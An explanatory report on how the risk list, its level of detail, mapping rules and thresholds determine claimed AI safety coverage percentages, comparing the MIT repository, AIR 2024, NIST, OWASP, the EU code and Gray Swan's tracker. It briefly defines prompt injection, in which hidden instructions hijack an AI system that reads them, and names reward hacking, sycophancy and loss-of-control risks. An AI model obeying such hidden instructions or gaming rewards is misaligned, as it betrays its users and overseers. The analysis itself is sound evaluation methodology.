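# How the choice of risk list shapes claims of complete AI safety coverage

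## What does it mean to cover a percentage of AI risks?

A coverage percentage is the share of a list of AI risks that a piece of safety work addresses. The list might include leaks of personal data, false medical advice and help with fraud. The safety work might be a set of tests, an organised attempt to break the system, or a set of protective measures. A company that has tested its chatbot for three of the ten risks on a list can report 30% coverage. Some claims reach 100%. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here*, the security company Palo Alto Networks says it provides "mitigation coverage" for all ten risks on a published list.

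A risk list is any published set of named AI risks. Some lists are flat, such as the OWASP (2025) list that supplies the ten risks in the Palo Alto Networks claim. OWASP is a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, and the ten risks concern AI agents, which are systems that use tools and act with little human supervision. Other lists are taxonomies, which arrange risks in levels from broad categories to narrow ones. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository* sorts more than 1,700 risks, taken from 74 earlier frameworks, into 7 domains and 24 subdomains. Its privacy and security domain, for example, has one subdomain for leaks of sensitive information and one for attacks on AI systems.

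Coverage claims are usually about test suites, red-teaming or controls. A test suite is a collection of evaluations for a model. Many of these are benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. The entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". A control is a technical or organisational measure meant to reduce a risk, such as a filter on a chatbot's answers or a rule that a person must approve each payment.

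Buyers ask for a coverage figure to learn what an audit examined. Regulators want one to compare auditors' work, and boards want one to compare with a target. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), writing from an auditing firm's point of view in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, say that the variety of risk lists frustrates both buyers and regulators. Security Boulevard (2026) described a sample board slide with "EU AI Act coverage" at 61% against a target of 90%.

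### The formula and its five choices

The calculation is a single division:

coverage percentage = 100 × (risks counted as covered) ÷ (risks on the list)

The percentage of AI risks covered depends on five choices. The first two are the list of risks and the level of detail at which to read it. The third is a mapping rule for deciding which listed risk a test belongs to. The fourth is a coverage threshold, the least evidence needed to count a risk as covered. The fifth is how much weight to give each risk, and the weights are equal unless a report states otherwise.

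In an invented example, a company runs eight tests on a customer-service chatbot, using a list of four broad risk categories: privacy, false information, discrimination and misuse. Two tests fall in each category, and the company counts a category as covered if it has at least one test. Coverage is therefore 4 out of 4, or 100%.

Suppose the company then splits each broad category into four finer ones. Privacy becomes leaks of training data, leaks from one customer to another, guesses about a customer's health or beliefs, and storage of data that the customer asked the company to delete. One privacy test looks for leaks of training data and the other for leaks between customers. No test looks for the guesses or the undeleted data. The same pattern holds in the other three broad categories, so the eight tests touch 8 of the 16 finer categories, and coverage is 50%, even though neither the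 chatbot nor the tests have changed.

A reviewer now points out eight risks missing from the company's list, including customers' overreliance on the chatbot and the electricity it uses. The tests cover none of these eight. Adding them brings the list to 24 categories, so coverage is 8 out of 24, or 33%.

The number of tests a category needs to count as covered can matter even more than the choice of list. If the company requires two tests per category, coverage on the broad list is still 100%, because every broad category has two tests. Coverage on the 16-category list is zero, because no category there has more than one test.

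| List | Categories | Coverage if one test is enough | Coverage if each category needs two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Finer division of the same ground | 16 | 50% | 0% |
| Finer division plus eight omitted risks | 24 | 33% | 0% |

The percentage covered depends partly on how many categories the risk list has. If each test counts towards only one category, and one test is enough to cover a category, eight tests can cover at most eight categories, however good they are. In the MIT repository, eight well-spread tests could cover all 7 domains but less than 0.5% of the individual entries.

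No level of detail is the natural one for a list of AI risks. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of what companies disclose about AI in their annual reports, had a language model label 100 mentions of AI risk in its own words, with no list to choose from. The model succeeded on 96 of them and produced 107 different labels, many of them near-duplicates, such as two wordings for AI-assisted fraud. The researchers then merged the labels by hand into eight themes, while their own fixed list has ten categories. A test that matched a single item would therefore cover 12.5% of the themes, 10% of the fixed list or just under 1% of the raw labels. The merged themes are plainly more useful than 107 overlapping labels, and the researchers preferred their fixed list for tracking change over time, but a different purpose could justify a different level of detail.

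The mapping rule matters when a test could fit more than one category. One of the invented company's tests tries to make the chatbot reveal another customer's home address, which could count as a leak between customers or as misuse by a stalker. If the rule lets each test count for two of the 16 finer categories, and no two tests share a category, the eight tests cover all 16 and coverage rises from 50% to 100%.

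Weights change the formula slightly. Let *c* be 1 for a covered risk and 0 for any other, and let *w* be the weight of each risk. Then

weighted coverage = 100 × (sum of *w* × *c* over all risks) ÷ (sum of *w* over all risks)

With equal weights, this is the same as the simple count. If the company judged each of its eight untested finer categories three times as important as each tested one, coverage on the 16-category list would fall from 50% to 25% (8 ÷ 32). Equal weighting is also a judgement about importance, though reports seldom present it as one.

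### Breadth, question share, depth and harm

Every figure in the example measures breadth, the share of listed risks that receive at least some testing. A figure of 100% does not imply that the testing effort was evenly spread, that the tests were hard, or that they dealt with most of the likely harm, though a reader may easily take it that way.

Breadth does not measure how evenly effort is spread. Suppose the company's eight tests contain 1,000 questions, with 930 in a single test for false information and 10 in each of the other seven. The tests still touch all four broad categories, so breadth is 100%, but the false information category receives 94% of the questions and the other three receive 2% each. Real benchmarks can also be lopsided. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) sorted the questions in six widely used benchmarks by the model behaviours and abilities named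 in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They found that on average 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate (to state falsehoods as fact), while none concerned the ability to evade human oversight.

Depth means how hard the tests push the model. Galdon Clavell and her co-authors follow one listed risk, the leak of personal data, through three tests of increasing pressure. Their figures come from a public benchmark for GPT-4-0314, an OpenAI model from 2023, so they illustrate the method but don't describe current models. Each test placed email addresses in the text given to the model and measured how often the model disclosed them. With no further prompting, the rate was 0%. It rose to 51% when the tester added one example of a model disclosing an address, and to 84% with three examples.

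If a test suite contained only the unprompted version, the leak of personal data would count as covered and the model would get a perfect score on it. Adding the two harder versions would reverse the finding without changing the coverage percentage. Requiring two tests per risk would not solve the problem, since both could be easy. Galdon Clavell and colleagues also separate three ways a model may leak personal data: it may disclose data from the current conversation, recall it from training, or pass it from one customer to another. Their entry for this risk shows that they had built tests for the first two but not the third. A single tick next to "leak of personal data" would hide that gap.

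The coverage formula counts whether someone tested for a risk, not what the result was. The company's chatbot could fail all eight tests and coverage would still be 100%.

The share of expected harm matters most to anyone the system might hurt, and breadth is a poor guide to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm", and categories on a list can differ greatly in both. Suppose that 15 of the invented company's 16 finer categories each account for one unit of expected harm a year, and that the last accounts for 85, for a total of 100. The tests touch eight of the 16 categories. Those eight account for 92% of the expected harm if they include the last category, but only 8% if they don't. In both cases, coverage is 50% on the 16-category list and 100% on the broad list.

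In principle, weighting each category by its expected harm could fix this, because weighted coverage would then be the share of expected harm that lies in tested categories. But the weights are hard to estimate. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on the proportion of passes and failures. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the distinction. In a worked illustration, Yu and colleagues combined benchmark failure rates with estimates of how often the relevant situations come up in real use, and found that systems with similar scores differed about tenfold in the risk they posed once deployed. Reliable estimates of that kind do not exist for most risks on most lists. Even with perfect weights, high coverage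 would not mean that harm had been reduced, because a test reduces harm only if someone acts on the result.

### Why software testing has a firmer denominator

Software engineers have argued about coverage for decades. Code coverage measures how much of a program a set of tests runs. The simplest form is statement coverage, which Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, define as the fraction of a program's executable statements that run during testing. Engineers can also count decisions, which are points where the program branches, or the combinations of conditions within those decisions. Inozemtseva and Holmes found that the developers' own tests for HSQLDB, a database program, covered 27% of statements, 17% of decisions, and 9% by the strictest of the study's three measures. According to TMAP's *Coverage type*, part of a guide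 to software testing, a coverage percentage is meaningless until it is clear which possibilities it counts.

Software testers also have to choose a denominator, but once they have chosen, the program determines the total. Two engineers who agree to count the statements in the same version of HSQLDB should reach the same number, and if one leaves out an awkward part of the program to raise the score, the other can notice. This makes it workable to require full coverage, as US aviation rules do for the most critical software in an aircraft, using a strict measure based on decisions and conditions.

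Even with a fixed total, high coverage does not guarantee thorough testing. A test suite that runs every line of a program can reach 100% without ever checking whether the output is right, as *A Brief Survey on Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (2022) points out. Researchers agree on what coverage counts but dispute how well it predicts fault detection. Inozemtseva and Holmes built 31,000 test suites for five large programs, planted errors in the programs, and found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and errors caught when they compared suites of equal size. They concluded that coverage is useful for finding neglected parts of a program but unsuitable as a target. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020), Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, including Holmes, later objected to holding suite size constant. In their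 own data, suites with higher coverage were more likely to detect real faults.

Chen and colleagues also explain why engineers use code coverage. The number of faults still hidden in a program is "unknowable", so engineers count something they can see instead. A list of AI risks has no such visible substitute. Its entries are the possible failures themselves, so calculating the percentage covered requires a total of the kind that software testers gave up trying to count.

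Analysts in nuclear power and aerospace can often specify and bound the ways a system may fail, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts. Analysts cannot do the same for the most capable AI systems, because these have general abilities and work in open-ended settings. As a result, published lists of AI risks differ in both content and level of detail. Jackson and colleagues found no objective criteria for when a set of risk scenarios is sufficient. They judge coverage to be partial even in cybersecurity, which has well-established taxonomies. For scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems, there are no past cases to build a list from.

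## How far do published risk lists disagree?

Published lists of AI risks overlap on a few broad subjects, such as discrimination and privacy, but otherwise differ widely. The best evidence comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, where the average list covered 8 of 24 subdomains and no list covered them all.

### The MIT comparison of 74 lists

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) tried to find every broad classification of AI risks. In April 2024 they searched Scopus, an index of academic papers, and seven preprint servers for English-language work that combined AI with words such as "taxonomy" and "risk". References and experts' suggestions brought the total to 17,288 records. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts using software that puts the records most likely to be relevant first, which let them stop after 7,945. They then assessed 91 documents in full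 and kept 43. By December 2025, experts had suggested another 122 documents, of which 31 qualified.

The team copied 1,725 risks from the 74 documents, staying close to the original wording. To sort them, it started with a 2022 taxonomy of language model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which had six broad areas. Many risks did not fit, especially safety failures, security flaws and competition between developers, so the team revised the categories over several rounds into the current 7 domains and 24 subdomains.

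Only five subdomains appear in more than half of the documents. Unfair discrimination appears in 63%, cyberattacks and weapons in 60%, privacy and unreliable performance in 56% each, and large-scale disinformation and surveillance in 51%. At the other end, 7% mention multi-agent risks, such as collusion between AI systems, and 3% mention AI welfare, the mistreatment of AI systems that might have experiences.

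Individual lists address between 1 and 20 of the 24 subdomains. A low count can reflect a narrow scope. Of the two documents that address only one subdomain, one deals only with harm to animals and the other only with risks from interacting AI systems. Measured coverage also depends on the level of detail, since the average document addresses 67% of the 7 domains but only about a third of the 24 subdomains.

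The first release, in August 2024, gave similar results. MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) reported that the average list mentioned 34% of the 23 subdomains then in use. The most complete list, a 2024 study of AI assistants by Iason Gabriel and colleagues, covered 70%. In the 2026 results, the same study covers 16 of 24 subdomains, or 67%. Its score fell because the MIT team had added a subdomain for multi-agent risks.

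### Can the MIT list serve as a neutral denominator?

The repository is an obvious candidate for a common denominator because it is public, draws on a wide search, and links each entry to its source. But it is built from other lists, so it leaves out any risk that none of them names. It also repeats risks that appear in several lists, since, as Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out, equivalent concepts from different sources appear as separate entries. The figure of 1,725 is therefore not a count of different risks.

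The number of listed risks also changes quickly. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the first version had about 770 entries and the fourth, released in December 2025, has more than 1,700. A test suite that matched 100 entries would cover about 13% of the first version and about 6% of the fourth.

The repository's coverage is incomplete. Slattery and colleagues could not place 13% of the extracted risks in any domain, because the descriptions lacked detail or did not describe a risk. They excluded documents that were not in English or that covered a single sector, and they advise users with a narrow interest, such as medical diagnosis, to consider a specialised list. The repository also does not record how likely or severe each risk is.

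The sorting still needs testing, because one researcher coded each risk, discussing it with the team where necessary, and nobody has yet checked whether outsiders would sort the risks the same way. The domains overlap, but the coders put each risk only in the most relevant place. For example, NIST's entry on information security covers both cyberattacks carried out with AI and attacks on AI systems. The MIT coding counts NIST as covering the subdomain for cyberattacks and weapons but not the one for attacks on AI systems. Counting both would raise NIST's score from 10 subdomains to 11.

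The boundaries between categories are also choices. An earlier draft had one category for AI systems that pursue their own goals, but the team later split it in two by making dangerous capabilities a separate category. Another draft gave lethal autonomous weapons their own category, but the final version groups them with cyberattacks and other weapons.

Each level of the repository also gives the same subject a different weight. Misinformation is one of 7 domains (14%), has 2 of the 24 subdomains (8%) and accounts for about 5% of the coded entries. For AI safety failures and limitations, the shares are 14%, 25% and 26%. A developer that tested thoroughly for misinformation and nothing else could report 14%, 8% or 5% coverage, depending on which level it counted.

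*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) reports a small trial in which 26 workers classified risks from AI agents at work using three taxonomies, including the MIT one, which was not designed for this setting. The workers found a category for at least 96% of the risks on every taxonomy, but 52% of their choices on the MIT taxonomy fell in a single domain, AI safety failures and limitations. A broad list can therefore include nearly every risk and still separate them poorly. If one test were enough to count a domain as covered, a single test could count as covering about half of these workplace risks. The result concerns only workplace agents, and the researchers were comparing the MIT taxonomy with one of their own.

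The repository is useful for finding risks that another list has left out, but it isn't a neutral standard for measuring coverage. A percentage based on it means little unless the version and level of detail are also given.

### How other lists were made, and what they leave out

**AIR 2024.** Some lists start from policies instead of research papers. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *AIR-BENCH 2024*, criticise public benchmarks for often taking their risk categories from earlier literature, intuition or common sense. Their benchmark uses a taxonomy from a companion study, *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024). For that study, researchers read every line of eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 company policies from nine AI developers, without using language models. They recorded the risks named and grouped them from the bottom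 up into four levels, with 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories.

Many of the 314 categories are variations on the same concern. Combining privacy violations with types of sensitive data, such as health records, produced 72 of them. Combining 20 protected characteristics, such as age, with kinds of discriminatory activity produced another 60. Privacy and discrimination therefore make up 2 of the 16 categories at the second level (13%) but 132 of the 314 at the finest level (42%).

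AIR 2024 omits company policies that the team found too general, including those of Microsoft and Amazon. It also omits the frameworks that developers use to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, because the team was looking for uses that companies prohibit by contract. This helps explain why the MIT researchers found nothing in AIR 2024 to place under AI safety failures.

The list's contents also depend on which governments wrote the policies. Some categories, such as subverting state power, come from Chinese rules and the policies of Chinese companies. According to the study itself, forcing companies to avoid some of these risks amounts to censorship. A developer in another country might reasonably refuse to cover such categories. The category for harm to workers' rights and jobs came only from a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

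**The NIST generative AI profile.** NIST published this voluntary guide in July 2024 for organisations that build or use generative AI. It has twelve risk areas:

- information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- confabulation, meaning false statements presented as fact
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias and homogenisation
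- human-AI configuration, which includes overreliance
- information integrity
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration, which concerns parts from outside suppliers

In the MIT coding, the profile has nothing on the quality of employment or on AI systems pursuing their own goals.

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that builds AI benchmarks, made **AILuminate** to test how well a system resists prompts designed to draw out dangerous, illegal or undesirable behaviour (Vanschoren, 2025, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*). Version 1.0 has twelve hazards: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, hate, defamation, privacy, intellectual property, sexual content and specialised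 advice. The list covers hazards that can appear in a chatbot's answer, so it leaves out job losses and electricity use.

**The OWASP list for language model applications.** This is separate from OWASP's list for AI agents and helps developers secure their products. The 2025 edition has ten entries:

- prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the developer's instructions
- disclosure of sensitive information
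- weaknesses in the supply chain
- poisoned data or models
- unsafe handling of outputs
- excessive agency, meaning too much freedom to act
- leaks of the system's own instructions
- weaknesses in the stores of text that a model searches
- misinformation
- unlimited use of computing resources

The list has ten entries because OWASP publishes it as a "Top 10". It leaves out most social harms, such as discrimination in hiring.

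The EU Code of Practice helps developers of general-purpose AI meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, it specifies four systemic risks, meaning risks that could cause harm on a very large scale. Vanschoren, working from the third draft, lists them as cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The final code, published in July 2025, kept all four, though developers must also look for others. The list leaves out everyday harms such as a single customer's leaked address.

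| List | Maker | Purpose | What it counts | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository, version 4 | MIT and partner institutions | Common reference | Whatever its sources call a risk | 7 domains, 24 subdomains, 1,725 entries |
| AIR 2024 | Researchers at universities and AI companies | Comparing policies and designing tests | Mostly prohibited uses and content | 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories |
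| NIST generative AI profile, 2024 | US standards agency | Voluntary risk management | A mixture of causes, behaviours and harms | 12 areas |
| AILuminate 1.0 | MLCommons | Testing chatbot answers | Hazardous kinds of answer | 12 hazards |
| OWASP list for language model applications, 2025 | OWASP | Securing software | Mostly weaknesses and attacks | 10 entries |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Independent experts, for the European Commission | Meeting legal duties | Large-scale threats | 4 specified risks |
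| Eticas taxonomy 3.0.0, 2026 | Eticas, an auditing firm | Planning audits | Harms, with their mechanisms recorded separately | 10 categories, 21 sub-groups, 70 subcategories |
| Workplace agent taxonomy, 2026 | King's College London, Nokia Bell Labs and others | Classifying risks at work | Mostly agent errors and their consequences | 15 categories, 44 subcategories |

The number of categories on a list says little about how much ground it covers. The MIT team scored three of these lists against its own:

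| List | Its own categories | MIT domains addressed | MIT subdomains addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST generative AI profile | 12 | 7 of 7 (100%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |
| AILuminate | 12 | 6 of 7 (86%) | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| AIR 2024 | 314 | 5 of 7 (71%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

AIR 2024 has 26 times as many categories as NIST's profile but addresses only one more subdomain. It ranks last of the three lists by number of domains addressed but first by number of subdomains.

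A short list can also be more detailed than a long one in places. The EU code treats cyber offence and weapons of mass destruction as separate risks, while the MIT taxonomy puts both in one subdomain. A developer that tested for all four risks specified in the EU code would cover 100% of that list but, on a plausible matching, only 3 of the 24 MIT subdomains (13%).

### Why the lists disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the lists serve different purposes. The workplace study by La Malfa and colleagues shows what general lists can miss in a particular setting. They gave a language model descriptions of 2,078 computer-based job tasks and had it generate 8,356 ways AI agents could cause problems. They added 233 documented incidents and failures, and extended an existing taxonomy until it covered them all. They then checked whether each of their 15 categories appeared in ten existing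 classifications, including AIR 2024 and the MIT repository.

Nine of the ten classifications fully covered discrimination, and seven fully covered physical risks. None fully covered operational failures, such as a disrupted workflow, or strategic failures. Eight did not cover operational failures at all, and seven did not cover strategic failures at all. Only two fully covered agents' erroneous actions, which made up 31% of the generated scenarios.

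The comparison checks only whether other lists contain the workplace categories, not the reverse, so the workplace taxonomy was bound to come out as the most complete. Its own method also had gaps, since none of the 8,356 generated scenarios concerned geopolitical or security risks. The researchers added that category only because real incidents required it. The gaps in the older lists are still informative, because a company that relied on one of them might never consider what happens when an agent halts its operations.

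Lists also disagree because they count different kinds of thing. An entry may be a cause, a capability, an event or a harm. The MIT taxonomy includes all four: competition between developers, dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks and environmental damage. Several entries can therefore describe stages of one chain. For example, competition might lead a developer to release a model that can write malicious code, which a criminal then uses in an attack.

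Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe the same problem in other catalogues, which may list "dataset bias", "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of team diversity" side by side. Dataset bias is a way the harm arises, discriminatory outcomes are the harm, and lack of team diversity is a possible root cause, so an auditor who ticks all three may have examined the same problem three times.

Eticas tries to avoid this in its taxonomy by listing harms as risks and recording separately how each harm comes about. For example, it counts worse outcomes for protected groups as one risk with four mechanisms, including barriers for disabled people and poorer service for some groups. To set the level of detail, the firm splits a risk that needs two different test methods and merges risks that auditors would always test together. This rule makes sense for an auditor, but it makes the number of risks depend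 on the testing methods available. The separation of harms from causes is also incomplete, since the taxonomy has a category for weak governance, which is more a cause of harm than a harm.

People who use different units can classify the same event differently. In the workplace trial, a family doctor classified a case in which an agent prescribed the wrong medication. The doctor said that the workplace taxonomy captured the danger to the patient, the MIT taxonomy emphasised the technical failure, and a third taxonomy, for generative AI, focused more on data and privacy.

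Risk lists sometimes use the same word for different risks. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which can mean that a model leaks personal details from its training data or that a government watches its citizens. A developer that tests only for leaked training data could therefore mark "privacy" as covered without having assessed surveillance.

Risk lists sometimes use different words for the same risk. NIST uses "confabulation" for what many researchers call "hallucination", and the MIT taxonomy uses "false or misleading information". Company policies also vary in wording. OpenAI's policy banned tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional, while a Google policy banned the unlicensed practice of any profession. AIR 2024 treated these as largely the same risk, but recorded accounting and government services separately because only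 Google's policy named them.

Risk lists can share a category but differ on the specific risks within it. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* divides harassment into 11 specific forms, such as bullying and publishing private details. Every company policy in the paper mentioned harassment, but no company named more than 6 of the 11 forms.

Lists also go out of date. Galdon Clavell and her co-authors found that the binding rules they examined were completed before or while AI agents came into wide use. Direct coverage of agents came mainly from frameworks written in 2025 or later specifically to address them.

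### One shared list or many?

The case for a shared list is strongest where people need to compare results. If two auditors use different lists, a buyer cannot tell whether 80% coverage from one is better than 60% from the other. Slattery and colleagues argue that inconsistent terms also hinder coordination among researchers, companies and governments, and they cite a joint US-EU roadmap that calls shared terminologies and taxonomies "essential". Safety is another argument for a shared list, because the average list addresses a third of the MIT subdomains, so someone who consults only one will probably miss risks that others have already identified.

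The case for many lists is that their users have different jobs. Galdon Clavell and her co-authors argue that researchers benefit from comprehensive catalogues, developers from lists arranged by stage of development, policymakers from lists of principles, and auditors from risks narrow enough to test. Eticas has an interest in this view because it sells audits and publishes one of the competing lists, but the workplace trial gives the view some support. Workers rated the specialised taxonomy slightly easier to use than the one for generative AI (5.75 against 5.46 on a seven-point scale) and preferred it in 54 of the 84 comparisons that were not ties. A software engineer looking for security flaws would likewise gain little from a list that gave equal space to job losses.

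These aims are compatible if people work from specialised lists and use a shared one for comparison. That requires a crosswalk, a table that matches the items of one list to those of another. Eticas has built one between its taxonomy and 18 other frameworks and graded how close each match is. The firm found that its taxonomy directly covers seven of NIST's twelve areas, partially covers four, and does not cover intellectual property.

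Mapping one list onto another loses some meaning, however. Eticas published ten matches across eight frameworks for its entry on worse outcomes for protected groups, and judged none of them exact. Outsiders cannot check the whole crosswalk because the firm has published only 32 of its 70 subcategories and keeps the rest internal while it develops them.

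## How does the same test suite score against different lists?

A test suite usually covers far more of its makers' own risk list than of anyone else's. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of 17 benchmarks for the most capable AI models, covers all nine risk areas the company chose for it. When reasonably matched to other lists, the same benchmarks cover two to four of the four systemic risks in the EU code and 6 to 13 of the 24 MIT subdomains.

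### Three benchmarks and 45 regulatory categories

Zeng and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in the 2024 paper that introduced their benchmark, AIR-Bench 2024. They matched three existing safety benchmarks to AIR 2024, the taxonomy drawn from government and company policies. They used its 45-category level as a compromise between categories too broad to be informative and too narrow to match accurately.

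HarmBench based its seven categories on four companies' policies and on research into misuse. HEx-PHI had 11 categories, influenced by the policies of OpenAI and Meta. SALAD-Bench combined eight earlier benchmarks. Each covered all of its own categories, but of the 45 regulatory categories, HarmBench covered 12 (27%), HEx-PHI 23 (51%) and SALAD-Bench 32 (71%).

At least eight of the 45 categories appeared in none of the three benchmarks. These included automated decision-making (such as approving loans), non-consensual nudity, unfair market practices and deterring people from taking part in democracy. A suite that combined all three could therefore cover at most 37 categories, or 82%.

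Two of the missing categories concerned discrimination, although discrimination appears in more of the 74 documents in the MIT repository than any other subject. Part of the gap may arise because AIR 2024 has a separate category for hate speech, so a prompt asking for insults about an ethnic group would not count as a test of discrimination.

These figures describe the benchmarks of 2024, and the team that produced them had an interest in the result because it was presenting a new benchmark to fill the gaps it had found. A different list might also have changed the ranking of the three benchmarks. Zeng and colleagues noted HarmBench's unique focus on catastrophic risks, which might have helped it on a list like the EU's.

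### What does full coverage of a parent list show?

AIR-Bench 2024 covers all 45 categories and all 314 narrower ones because its prompts were written for each category in turn. Language models drafted the prompts, and experts revised them until every narrow category had between 5 and 10. Adding versions in uncommon dialects and versions that appealed to authority brought the total to 5,694 prompts, an average of 18 per narrow category.

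Full coverage shows that the team carried out its plan. It also lets anyone interested in a particular category look up how models behaved on it. For example, Zeng and colleagues could report results for only the 23 categories that they matched to the EU's AI Act.

A full score against the list a benchmark was built from does not show that the list is complete. According to the MIT team's coding, a benchmark that follows AIR 2024 exactly would score 100% on AIR 2024 but 46% on the MIT subdomains, and zero on the subdomains for AI safety failures and limitations.

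Full coverage also does not show that the tests measure what matters most about each risk. One AIR-Bench prompt contains a fictional customer's finances and an instruction to decide whether the customer qualifies for a $50,000 loan. The model gets full marks for refusing. The prompt cannot measure whether the model would treat applicants fairly if a bank used it to make such decisions.

### How much can the level of detail change the score?

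SALAD-Bench touches 32 of the 45 categories. From that figure, we can work out only a lower and an upper limit on how many of the 314 narrower categories it touches.

A suite touches a broad category if it tests at least one of the narrower categories inside it. SALAD-Bench touches 32 broad categories, so it tests at least 32 of the 314 narrower ones, or 10%.

SALAD-Bench misses 13 broad categories. Each contains at least one narrower category, so the suite can cover at most 301 of the 314 narrower categories, or 96%.

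In general, if a suite touches *k* of *m* broad categories, and these divide into *n* narrower ones, then

lowest possible coverage = 100 × *k* ÷ *n*

highest possible coverage = 100 × (*n* − (*m* − *k*)) ÷ *n*

| Benchmark | Its own categories | The 45 AIR 2024 categories | Lowest possible share of the 314 | Highest possible share of the 314 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 100% | 27% | 4% | 89% |
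| HEx-PHI | 100% | 51% | 7% | 93% |
| SALAD-Bench | 100% | 71% | 10% | 96% |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The ranges for the first three benchmarks overlap so much that HarmBench, which scores lowest on the 45 categories, could in principle touch more of the 314 than SALAD-Bench does.

We can narrow the range of possible scores by looking at how AIR 2024 divides its broad categories. It has 60 narrow categories for discrimination, and SALAD-Bench missed both of the broad discrimination categories. If all 60 fall under those two, SALAD-Bench misses those 60 and at least one more for each of the other 11 broad categories it missed, or at least 71 in total. The most it could cover then falls from 96% to 77% of the narrow categories.

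Measuring coverage by broad category can hide weaknesses in narrower ones. When Zeng and colleagues tested 22 models, the models refused hate speech more consistently than any other broad category. Nearly all refused to write hate speech about age, but many often complied when the target was gender, occupation or genetic information. A suite whose only hate speech prompts concerned age would have covered the broad category without detecting those failures.

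### What happens when the list changes?

Revising the list can also change a score. When the MIT team added a subdomain for multi-agent risks, a suite that covered 16 of the original 23 subdomains (70%) would have dropped to 16 of 24 (67%), just as the study of AI assistants did. If the suite already contained a multi-agent test, which had matched nothing on the old list, its score would have risen to 17 of 24 (71%).

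Merging categories has a similar effect. The suite would have scored 16 of 22 (73%) if the MIT team had merged two uncovered subdomains from the original 23, and 15 of 22 (68%) if the team had merged two covered ones.

A suite's score can also change when a company revises its list. Zeng and colleagues matched OpenAI's usage policy from before January 2024 to 31 of the 45 AIR 2024 categories, and the version revised that month to 32. The new policy dropped the category for military uses, so it kept at most 30 of the original 31. A suite that covered all 31 of the old policy's categories and no others would have fallen from 100% to 94% at best (30 of 32).

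In the same study, two newer versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo refused fewer than 10% of the military requests. A report could have left this result out and still shown 100% coverage of the new policy.

### A current example: the Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan's tracker covers five areas of general risk and four of catastrophic risk. According to IT Business Net's *Gray Swan Launches Frontier Hazard Tracker to Advance Independent AI Safety Measurement* (2026), a repost of the company's press release, Gray Swan developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with the chipmaker NVIDIA. Those 12 concern general risks, which leaves at most five for the four catastrophic areas.

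The table below matches the nine areas to the EU and MIT lists. The matches are not Gray Swan's own, and they follow four rules:

- A listed risk counts as covered if the tracker tests any part of it.
- One risk area can match several listed risks.
- Matches rest on the names of the risk areas and on six benchmarks that Gray Swan describes or reports on the tracker's front page: chemical misuse, biological misuse, reward hacking, indirect prompt injection, sycophancy and dark patterns.
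- A question mark means the match is doubtful. The low figure leaves out doubtful matches and the high figure includes them.

| Gray Swan's risk areas | The EU code's four systemic risks | The 24 MIT subdomains |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Cyber offence (?) | Attacks on AI systems |
| Data protection | None | Loss of privacy |
| Harmful content | None | Exposure to toxic content |
| Human–AI interaction | None | Overreliance (?), loss of human agency (?), false or misleading information (?) |
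| Bias | None | Unfair discrimination, unequal performance across groups (?) |
| Chemical | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Cyberattacks and weapons, dangerous capabilities (?) |
| Biological | Same as for chemical | Same as for chemical |
| Harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation | Fraud and targeted manipulation (?), large-scale disinformation and surveillance (?) |
| Loss of control | Loss of control (?) | AI systems pursuing their own goals |
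| **Low figure: 9 of 9 (100%)** | **2 of 4 (50%)** | **6 of 24 (25%)** |
| **High figure: 9 of 9 (100%)** | **4 of 4 (100%)** | **13 of 24 (54%)** |

The score on the EU list ranges from 50% to 100%, depending on two judgements. One is whether the security area includes cyber offence, meaning the use of AI to attack other systems. The security benchmark that Gray Swan names, indirect prompt injection, tests whether an outsider can hijack an AI system by hiding instructions in material it reads, so it doesn't cover cyber offence.

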